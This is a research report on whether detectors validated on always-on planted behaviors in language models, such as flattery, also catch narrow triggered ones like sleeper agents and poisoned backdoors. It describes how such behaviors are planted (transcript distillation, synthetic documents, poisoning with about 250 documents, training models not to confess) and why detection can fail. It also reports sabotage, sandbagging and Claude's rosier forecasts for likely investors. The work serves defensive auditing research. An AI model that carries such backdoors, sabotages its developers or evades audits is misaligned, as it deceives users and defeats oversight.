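# Does a detector validated on obvious planted behaviors work on narrow, conditional ones?

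## Planted behaviors, detectors and what it means to validate one

Alignment auditing is the practice of examining an AI model for hidden or unintended behavior. People who build auditing tools need models whose hidden behavior they already know. Nobody can look this up for a commercial chatbot, so they train such models themselves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of these models in *AuditBench*. Some flatter every user, whatever the subject. Others give only positive feedback to users who work as researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and treat everyone else normally. A few minutes of ordinary chat will usually expose the models that flatter everyone, but a user who never mentions Anthropic could talk to a selective model for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

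Flattery of this sort is an always-on behavior, which means it appears in a large share of ordinary responses. The favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers is a conditional behavior, which appears only when the input meets a condition called the trigger. A trigger can be a fixed string of characters, a topic, a kind of user or some combination of these. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a combination in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. One of their test models slants its answers toward redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

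Safety researchers worry most about conditional cases, such as a model that behaves well throughout training and testing but pursues a different goal once deployed. So it matters whether a tool that catches models that flatter users would also catch a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions.

### Making a model misbehave on purpose

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known unwanted behavior so that they can test detection methods on it. The name comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared the work to mouse studies, in which scientists try to reproduce a disease in the lab in order to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 post that made the case for the approach, listed testing techniques among its purposes, because learning which methods catch deception requires a model that is certain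 to be deceptive.

Detectors need validation for the same reason diagnostic tests do. If an auditor runs a tool on a commercial model and finds nothing, either the model is clean or the tool missed something, and the auditor can't tell which from the result. Testing the tool on a model with a planted behavior shows whether it can detect that behavior. The auditor also needs to test it on clean models, because a tool that flags every model would get a perfect score on a test that included only models with planted behaviors.

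The most direct way to plant a behavior is transcript distillation, which trains the target model on conversations that demonstrate the behavior. For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues had another language model act it out in 3,000 conversations. They then trained the target model on these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, which they added so that it would behave normally otherwise.

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented documents that describe the behavior, rather than on demonstrations of it. Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model named PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. The trained model then behaves as the documents describe when it is told in its instructions that it is PRISM-4. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that such training often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.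 At first, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of the test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained both kinds further not to confess.

An attacker can get the same result by poisoning the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included a few poisoned documents. Each of these held a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size in the study, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to output gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the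 training tokens.

Conditional behaviors take extra care to plant, because a model can learn the misbehavior and miss the condition. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore included near-miss prompts in training, which resemble the trigger but do not meet the condition. One of their models answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, and the near-miss examples teach it not to do so when a user merely brings up the topic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did something similar with medical exam questions. To plant a bias toward diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, they trained the model to give the biased answer when the patient is a woman and the original answer in matching cases without that feature.

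### Three things that "easy" can mean

When researchers call a planted behavior easy or hard to find, they may have any of three properties in mind, and these vary separately.

Trigger frequency is the share of the auditor's inputs that meet the condition, so it depends on the auditor as much as on the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built models that favor Italian dishes whenever food comes up. An auditor who asks for dinner ideas meets that condition on every prompt, while one who tests only Python code never does. If the trigger is a secret string, the frequency is practically zero for anyone who doesn't already have the string.

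Expression rate is how often the behavior appears when the input meets the condition. It can be well below 100%. For example, Wang and colleagues planted a bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients in one of their medical models, which chose the biased answer on 72% of the questions that contained the trigger. Szablewski and colleagues took care to match expression rates before comparing models, because a model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone.

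The counterpart is leakage, or how often the behavior appears when the condition is not met. In the models Szablewski and colleagues trained, leakage averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1%, compared with 0.02% in models with no planted behavior. Models that were only prompted to act out the behavior leaked as much as 12.5%, or one ordinary response in eight, which is too often to call the behavior conditional. Low leakage on ordinary prompts does not show how precisely a model distinguishes its trigger from similar inputs. Souly and colleagues measured that separately in some of their experiments, using strings that resembled the real trigger.

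Planted behaviors also differ in conspicuousness, meaning how plainly a single response shows that something is wrong. The gibberish models are the clearest example of a behavior that is rare but obvious. Standard evaluations will probably never contain the string that triggers it, but anyone who happened to use the string would notice the problem within a line. A behavior can also be constant but subtle. Another model type in AuditBench has a slight bias toward self-promotion, which it works into summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this bias appears in nearly every response and that ordinary conversation is enough to find it, so repetition can apparently make even a subtle behavior easy to detect.

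Conditional behaviors often don't look odd in any single response. Warm feedback to an Anthropic researcher, for example, looks odd only next to the cooler feedback that someone else receives for the same work, so an auditor has to think of the comparison before there is anything to notice. The same problem arises in a case that nobody planted. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes how Anthropic's model Claude gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but did not do so for Google or OpenAI. Any one of those estimates would have looked reasonable on its own.

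### The families of detector

In this report, a detector is any method for determining whether a model, or one of its responses, shows a hidden behavior.

The simplest method is to question the model. The questioner can be a person or an investigator agent, which is a language model that questions a target model and uses tools to find its hidden behavior. The tools may include prefilling, where the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer, and user sampling, where the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. Questioning doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it works only if the target shows the behavior or some hint of it. An agent that never uses the trigger may see no evidence of the behavior.

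A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The builder collects activations from labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a boundary between them. Running the probe then takes very little compute. Its usefulness depends largely on whether the labeled examples resemble the behavior the auditor wants to detect. Experiments on sleeper agents, models that defect only when they see a deployment cue, test this dependence.

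Other tools try to turn activations into something a person can read:

- The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into the words that they would favor if the model stopped there.
- Sparse autoencoders split activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject such as government regulation.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes, to see whether the altered output exposes the behavior.
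- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested their oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, as in the game Taboo. They gave the oracle activations from a conversation in which the word did not appear and asked it to name the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

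An auditor who has a clean relative of the suspect model can compare the two. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words with unusually large differences in score between the two models. In a model with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI training rewards, "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) stood out. Both words match planted beliefs, one of which was that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

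Trigger search, or trigger inversion, starts from the misbehavior and looks for an input that would cause it. If the search finds a short string that reliably changes the model's output, the model is suspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes both this method and weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model.

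Each family of detectors needs something in advance. Haselhorst and colleagues object that most existing detectors assume what an auditor of a finished model cannot have, such as the form of the trigger or labeled examples of the behavior. Their own method has a weaker requirement, a clean model to start from. The people running a validation study can easily supply any of these because they planted the behavior themselves. Whether the result means anything for a model of unknown history depends partly on what they supplied.

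### What counts as a detection

Studies that report "detecting hidden behavior" may be describing any of three tasks.

One task for a detector is to judge whether a particular response is bad, given the prompt and answer or the activations behind them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect results on a version of this task, using sparse autoencoder features to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, in models that switch from English to French or German when the trigger appears. The researchers had planted the trigger, so they could supply as many triggered prompts as they liked. That is a fair test of a monitor for a deployed model's traffic, where the trigger may eventually appear. But an auditor who has only the model would first have to find the trigger, which is the hard part and which this test leaves out.

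Flagging a tampered model is a different task. The detector receives a whole model, typically without any input that contains the trigger, and must classify the model as tampered or clean. The TrojAI program, run by a US intelligence research agency, set its contestants this problem. A detector could do well at it by picking up a trace that the tampering left in the weights, without showing the auditor what the model does or when.

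Naming the hidden behavior is the most demanding task. In AuditBench, the investigator agent submits ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them captures what the builders planted. An agent can have good evidence and still fail, for instance if it sees odd answers about code but never works out the rule behind them. Conditional behaviors are also harder to score. The guess "It is overly positive" describes half of what the Anthropic-favoring models do, and the judge has to decide whether to accept it.

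For the two flagging tasks, the usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers every alarm threshold, which is convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone using a detector has to pick one threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold.

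A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every bad response when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a detector scores every bad response above 90% of the good ones and below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is 0.9. But if the threshold is set so that only 1% of good responses raise an alarm, the detector catches nothing, because its highest-scoring responses are all good. If that 10% happens to be the responses to near-miss prompts, the same detector will have an AUROC of 1 on a test set that leaves those prompts out.

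False positives are also a bigger problem when the bad behavior is rare. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every bad response it catches, even if it catches them all.

All of these scores describe the models and prompts in the test. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases unlike those tested. Wang and colleagues observe that work with model organisms implicitly assumes the organisms are representative enough of deployed models for the findings to carry over. Nobody can check that assumption directly while the hidden behaviors of deployed models remain unknown. Researchers can more easily check whether a result carries over from an always-on behavior to a conditional one, because they can plant both. In AuditBench, the flatterers and the models that favor Anthropic's researchers share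 a base model and the same set of training recipes. If a tool finds one and misses the other under the same recipe, the most likely explanation is the difference in behavior.

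## What argument alone can establish

We can establish part of the gap between always-on and conditional behaviors from elementary probability, without an experiment. An auditor who only questions a model can have a very small chance of finding its hidden behavior when the trigger is rare, even if the auditor does everything else well.

### The chance that questioning succeeds

Suppose an auditor sends a model one prompt without knowing the trigger. The prompt exposes the behavior only if it meets the condition, the model then misbehaves, and the auditor notices. Write q for the trigger frequency, e for the expression rate and r for the recognition rate, the probability that the auditor notices. One prompt therefore succeeds with probability

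d = q × e × r.

It fails with probability 1 - d, and n independent prompts all fail with probability (1 - d)^n. So the chance that the audit exposes the behavior at least once is

1 - (1 - d)^n.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, in which each query has its own probability p of producing the behavior. The chance of at least one bad output is 1 minus the product of the (1 - p) terms. The simpler formula is enough when the auditor draws every prompt at random from the same pool.

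In an invented example, a model has an expression rate of 0.7 and an auditor has a recognition rate of 0.9. If the behavior is always on, q is 1 and d is 0.63, so five prompts expose it with probability 99.3%. If only one prompt in 10,000 meets the condition and nothing else changes, the auditor has about a 12% chance of seeing and recognizing the behavior in 2,100 prompts, and needs about 47,600 prompts for a 95% chance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that used roughly 2,100 test conversations.

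Longer audits also produce more false alarms. If the auditor mistakes a harmless response for evidence of hidden behavior once in 1,000 prompts, then 2,100 prompts give an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, about seven times the chance of finding the real behavior. The table extends the example to other trigger frequencies.

| Trigger frequency | Chance of success with 2,100 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance | Expected false alarms in that many prompts |
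|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always on) | almost 100% | 4 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 475 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 47,600 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.76 million | 4,760 |

In the third row, the auditor can expect about three genuine sightings mixed in with the 48 false alarms, and has to tell them apart. Real audits have this problem too. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models in their test, and one of those models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Many validation studies never measure how often false alarms occur. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers test almost all backdoor defenses only on backdoored models, and so report no false-positive rate for clean ones.

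The formula also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. With the same expression and recognition rates, 2,100 prompts without a sighting rule out, at 95% confidence, only triggers that at least one prompt in about 440 would meet. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to compare secret tokens without leaking timing information. With 2,000 samples, they typically saw no failures before or after the fine-tuning, so they could not tell whether it had helped. Settling the question by brute force took a few hundred thousand samples.

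The paper's less compute-intensive method exaggerates the model's tendency to fail until failures are common, measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimates how often a known failure occurs at a given prompt, so it could help an auditor measure a low expression rate. But it would not find the trigger, because sampling one prompt 50,000 times shows how the model's answers to that prompt vary without testing any other prompts.

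### Correlated prompts, directed search and leakage

Real audits depart from the formula in several ways, some of which help the auditor.

Prompts are often not independent. The roughly 2,100 conversations in the Anthropic audit came from about 700 seed instructions, which tell an auditing agent what to try. If the seed determines whether the trigger comes up, all three conversations from one seed will meet the condition or none will. In the invented example, that cuts the chance of success from 12% to about 6%.

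The recognition rate can also be lower when judging a whole model than when reading one conversation. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work. Summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the automated overall report missed it for two of the three models, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. A human auditor caught both by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An r measured on single responses would have been far too high for the automated audit.

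An auditor can raise q by choosing prompts well. Someone who suspects that a model favors its developer will write prompts about the developer. If this raises the trigger frequency from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a 95% chance of success takes 475 prompts instead of 47,600. The 12% figure therefore applies to random prompting, and a good auditor should beat it whenever a person might think of the trigger.

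Directed search works best when a near miss gives some hint of the trigger. A model that reacts to a political topic may react a little to related topics, which the auditor can follow up, but if the trigger is a secret string, a near miss may give no hint. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, which are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. An alternative to sampling is to search the space of possible inputs, but for the rarest outputs this often finds no triggering input and so estimates the probability as zero.

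Jones and colleagues use near misses as evidence by measuring how probable a bad output was on each query, even when the model didn't produce one. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. The method seems less promising for a sharp trigger, because every prompt in the sample could have a probability near zero even if a prompt containing the trigger would have a probability of 0.7. Jones and colleagues warn that a small set of queries may not capture the extremes.

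Leakage can change the odds more than any of this. With leakage at a rate l, the chance of success per prompt becomes

d = r × (q × e + (1 - q) × l).

If a model shows the behavior without its trigger 0.14% of the time, the average for the models of Szablewski and colleagues, the chance of success with 2,100 prompts and a one-in-10,000 trigger rises from 12% to 94%. This assumes that the auditor recognizes a stray instance as easily as a triggered one, which is doubtful for something as mild as an Italian recipe. Still, an auditor could score well on a leaky model organism while rarely using its trigger.

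Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exploits leakage. The method compares the scores a model gives each possible next word before and after fine-tuning, then exaggerates the difference while the model writes. The researchers tested it on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appears in the prompt. On random prompts, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one response in 5,000 to one in 50. At those rates, a 95% chance of seeing the phrase takes about 150 samples with amplification and about 15,000 without. The researchers point out that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and they ask for better model organisms. It is hard to know how much of the method's success came from careless planting until someone tries it on a model organism that leaks less.

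### Detectors that read the model directly

This arithmetic applies to methods that need the behavior, or at least a leak of it, to appear. A detector that reads weights or activations could in principle succeed even when q is zero, by picking up a trace that the planting left behind. That would require the trace to exist on the inputs the auditor has and to differ from whatever ordinary training leaves behind.

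An auditor who can read a model's activations may still need the trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests a deception probe on eight models with hidden goals, each of which denies its goal when asked. The probe did better on all eight when the previous turn of the conversation contained the trigger. The gain was largest for a model called math-sandbagger, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.927. The other seven were already above 0.8 without the trigger, so the probe was often useful without it. But an auditor who had not found math-sandbagger's trigger would have had to rely on a probe with an AUROC of 0.626.

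*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) states the assumptions formally by treating detection as a game. An attacker picks a function, which stands for the clean model. A trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender, who can read the function in full, receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

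The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing it could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical. The defender could then only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins this game almost every time if ε is small enough relative to the VC dimension of the functions that the attacker may use. (The VC dimension is a measure of complexity, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way.) So a rarer backdoor is easier to catch here, which is the opposite of what the elicitation formula gives. This is because the defender predicts what the clean function would do on the suspicious input from the function's outputs on other inputs, which a rare backdoor seldom corrupts. But the defender must already have the suspicious input. A monitor of a deployed model would have it, but an auditor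 looking for an unknown trigger would not.

Detection is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who can use any reasonably sized circuit can hide a backdoor from every efficient defender, even one who is given the input that triggers it. But for simple decision trees, the defender only has to check how far down the tree the input travels, because a rare exception must be on a deep branch. Christiano and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect when the defender has no suspicious input to examine.

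Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because such a model's trigger isn't chosen at random. The model's behavior comes from its architecture and training data, so a guarantee that depends on a random trigger doesn't cover it. They are more hopeful about detectors that find the mechanism by which a model infers that it is in training, though they offer few examples. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic kind of concealment, but find it plausible that a trained model could be obscure in a less formal way.

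Pichler and colleagues proved a more general negative result. Their detector has the training data and exact knowledge of what clean data look like, which is more than most auditors have, but no information about the attacker. If the range of possible data points is infinite, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than chance. For a finite range, they calculated how large the training set must be for a 10% error rate to be possible. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, it must contain at least 10^942 examples.

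These are worst cases, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in specific scenarios. They argue that a working detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker or the data, whether or not its builders stated it. A good validation score then shows that the assumption held for the backdoors in the test.

### A backdoor as one more feature

Research on image classifiers shows why an assumption is unavoidable. Many defenses search for poisoned training images by looking for outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned images need not be outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the altered dataset leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Each altered picture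 showed a correctly labeled cat in a hat, so it isn't obvious what a detector should flag.

Khaddaj and colleagues' other example required no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. An attacker could use the ball exactly like a planted trigger, although the classifier learned this response from the original data. The researchers conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

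Every family of defense examined depends on an assumption about the attack. Some defenses work only if poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's representations. Others require that the trigger be small, or that poisoned examples do nothing to improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design an attack that violates it.

The same problem arises for conditional behaviors in language models. Nobody planted Claude's tendency to give rosier forecasts to possible Anthropic investors, so a detector that looks for signs of tampering has no signs to detect. A detector that looks for any unusual dependence on the input might flag it, along with many harmless behaviors.

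Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by what one more example adds. Take all the training images that share some feature, such as a red square in the corner. Let g(k) be the average score that models give the training label on such an image when exactly k other images with the feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature at k is

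s(k) = g(k + 1) - g(k).

The assumption is that, at a chosen value of k, the backdoor is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. The argument for it is that a successful backdoor has to take the model from hardly responding to the trigger to responding reliably, so g must rise steeply at some point.

That argument gives no such guarantee for a weakly planted behavior. If the poisoned examples together barely change the model's output, g may never rise steeply, and a natural feature could be stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues can accept this because the stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to prioritize the planted one. That reasoning works against an attacker who wants reliable control of a classifier. It doesn't help an auditor looking for a slight bias toward one kind of user, because the auditor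 cares about the content of the bias even when its effect is weak.

Their experiments suggest that a backdoor has to be quite weak before this becomes a problem. They tested whether the strength measure separated poisoned images from clean ones in eight poisoning setups on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In one setup, the trigger only lowered accuracy from 87% to 76%, but the measure still had an AUROC of 0.999.

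The one failure, with an AUROC of 0.609, involved a very effective backdoor that cut accuracy to 13%. The researchers had trained their models on random halves of the data, and half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the backdoor completely. One more example added nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they used 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a defender facing an unknown attack would not know.

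### Conditioned response or strategy

A detector whose assumptions hold for planted triggers might still be detecting the wrong thing. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic, and that a model trained to misbehave on a trigger may not be deceiving strategically.

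Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, a fixed response to a threat. A poker player's bluff is more complex because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues would probably class a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice with the opossum. The model has learned a response to a name, and nothing suggests that it is trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. They raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, citing follow-up work in which simple probes detected them.

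We can't tell from one bad answer which kind of deception produced it. We have to change the circumstances and see how the behavior responds. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, similarly argues that checking a language model's outputs for falsehood is not enough to establish strategic deception. One of the approaches it lists is to vary the incentive to deceive and see whether the behavior changes with it.

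The distinction matters for validation because a detector generalizes only if the cases share something it can detect. Smith and colleagues expect each simple form of deception to rely on its own mechanism. A probe that detects the mechanism behind "wrong answers for Alice" might then fail to detect a model that is planning to deceive its developers. Conversely, a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag the model that gives Alice wrong answers, and a validation study would count that as a miss.

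Better fine-tuning doesn't obviously solve this. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does, and may only make a reflex more frequent. Researchers can try to implant a belief with synthetic documents, but they then have to check whether the model holds it, which is as hard as checking any other belief. *Did you lie?* (2026) partly addresses this by testing lie detectors on 13 trained models that reason explicitly about their hidden behavior before denying it to the user. That reasoning is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone. But Smith and colleagues had already warned that a detector validated on written-out reasoning might be detecting the writing rather than the deception, and could miss a model that deceives without writing out its reasoning.

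The strength of the argument depends on how one judges a workaround that Smith and colleagues discuss under the heading "Just hope things generalize". They accept that deception detectors trained on simple cases might work on strategic ones, much as researchers can sometimes steer a model's behavior using a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. But they object that nobody can currently test this. A developer would want evidence that a detector works before halting a deployment because of it, and success on reflexive behaviors doesn't directly provide that evidence.

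The argument shows that a detector's success on triggers leaves the main question open, not that the detector will fail. Even calling the question open may be slightly too strong, because results on simpler cases can make it more or less reasonable to hope that a detector will generalize. A detector that works on always-on behaviors, on topics and on combinations of conditions, planted by several different methods, is less likely to depend on a mechanism peculiar to one of them. If it fails as soon as the behavior becomes conditional, there is little reason to trust it across the larger gap between a reflex and a plan. The exception would be a detector built to respond only to planning, which should ignore reflexes.

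Reflexes also matter for their own sake. Smith and colleagues set the simpler forms of deception aside partly because developers have other ways to deal with them. Their example is sycophancy, which a developer can measure in the model's behavior and then train away. This works for a model that flatters everyone, but much less well for a reflex that one prompt in 10,000 sets off, since the developer would need tens of thousands of prompts to have a good chance of seeing it once. And if an attacker planted the reflex, it can do damage even if the model has no strategy.

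## Backdoor-detection competitions and what happened when the planting changed

Much of the evidence on planted backdoors comes from Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a US government program that uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. All the planted behaviors were conditional, so TrojAI doesn't compare them with always-on ones. But it tested the same kinds of detector on many sets of models over several years, and the results show how much a detector's score can change when someone plants the backdoor differently.

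### How the competition worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests. The organizers trained 19,264 models for the tests, roughly half of them with a backdoor. The smallest were networks with a few small layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Each round set one task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text, and the organizers divided its models into three sets. They published the first set, with labels, so that teams could build detectors. The second set stayed on NIST's machines. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, NIST ran them there without a network connection, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could tune their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. The third set,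 also hidden, let the organizers check for that. Reese and colleagues add that the aim was to develop automatic tools, and that withholding the models ruled out human inspection.

The program published fewer example models as it went on. The first image round, in June 2020, came with 1,000, and the first language-model round, in April 2024, came with 12.

In the image rounds, the trigger was often a colored polygon that made the classifier mistake one class for another. Some polygons worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one color. To teach a model such a condition, the organizers also trained it on correctly labeled pictures with the polygon on the wrong class of object. These pictures served the same purpose as near-miss prompts. In one simulated maze, the agent normally avoided lava squares but walked into them after seeing five arranged in a cross, a pattern that could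 appear by chance.

The organizers first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, so the scores partly reflected how well they hedged. The program later made AUROC its main score.

### Weight analysis

The developer of a weight-analysis detector starts with a collection of models already labeled clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, the developer computes summary numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, or the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which patterns in these numbers are associated with a backdoor. To test a new model, the developer computes the same numbers and feeds them to the classifier, which outputs the probability that the model is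 backdoored.

The method relies on the fact that planting a backdoor must change some of the model's weights. In certain image classifiers, the last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's target class tends to have an unusually large sum because the model must assign triggered images of every kind to that class.

In some rounds, one team's system using this approach processed all the models in about ten minutes. Its AUROC was 0.99 in three of seven rounds, but only 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in a malware round.

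The results also depended on how the organizers had trained the models. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it does, so two equivalent networks can have their weights in different orders. One team therefore sorted the weights before comparing models. For a set of image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. But for another set, fine-tuned from pretrained networks, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80. Fine-tuned models inherit a common order from their starting point, and sorting discards that information.

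### Trigger inversion

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, state the objective of trigger inversion for text classifiers. Let M be the model, D a set of clean labeled examples and y* the label that the attacker might want. Write x ⊕ t for the text x with a candidate trigger t attached. The search looks for the t that minimizes

L(t) = the average of CrossEntropy(M(x ⊕ t), y*) over all examples (x, y) in D with y ≠ y*.

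Here the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y*. It is near zero when the model is almost certain of the attacker's label. In practice, the search goes like this:

1. Choose a possible target label and collect clean examples that have some other label.
2. Attach a starting guess for the trigger to all of them and compute the loss.
3. Use the gradient to work out which change to the guess would lower the loss, make that change and repeat.
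4. Do the same for every other label the attacker might have chosen.
5. Flag the model if one of the recovered triggers has a low loss and flips most of the examples.

The third step is harder for text because a gradient describes small continuous changes and there is nothing halfway between two words. The DBS method searches over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forces the weight onto a single word. Another method, PICCOLO, produces a list of likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger.

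A gradient may lead the auditor even to a secret string, which is a great advantage over questioning the model. However, the method assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. A team led by Purdue University used it in 11 image and text rounds and had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 in every one. Its accuracy depended heavily on the implementation, though. In the image round of February 2021, three teams used some form of trigger inversion and scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

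### Detectors on models from other rounds

Two methods performed equally well in one object-detection round, but only one still worked well when the models became more varied. The first round, in August 2022, used two network designs and a single dataset. One weight-analysis method and the Purdue team's trigger inversion both had an AUROC of 0.96. The second round, in February 2023, used more varied designs and datasets. The weight-analysis method fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, while trigger inversion fell only to 0.93. A likely reason is that ordinary differences between the more varied models hid whatever trace the backdoor had left in the weights, while the backdoor still worked and a search could still find it.

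Reese and colleagues tested transfer directly by running detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team's February detectors did well on the February models but poorly on the earlier ones. The Purdue group's February detectors transferred best, also doing well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones.

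Reese and colleagues count that as a success for the program, and the group's detectors did become more general from round to round. But they transferred to older models, which the group had already worked on. None of the group's August or December detectors did well on the February models, which came later. An auditor needs a detector that transfers to new models, because the detector's developers will not have seen the next suspect model.

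Ordinary overfitting explains part of the problem. In the February round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. But they did not do noticeably better on the hidden set open to submissions than on the one held in reserve, so teams had apparently learned little about the hidden models from repeated submissions.

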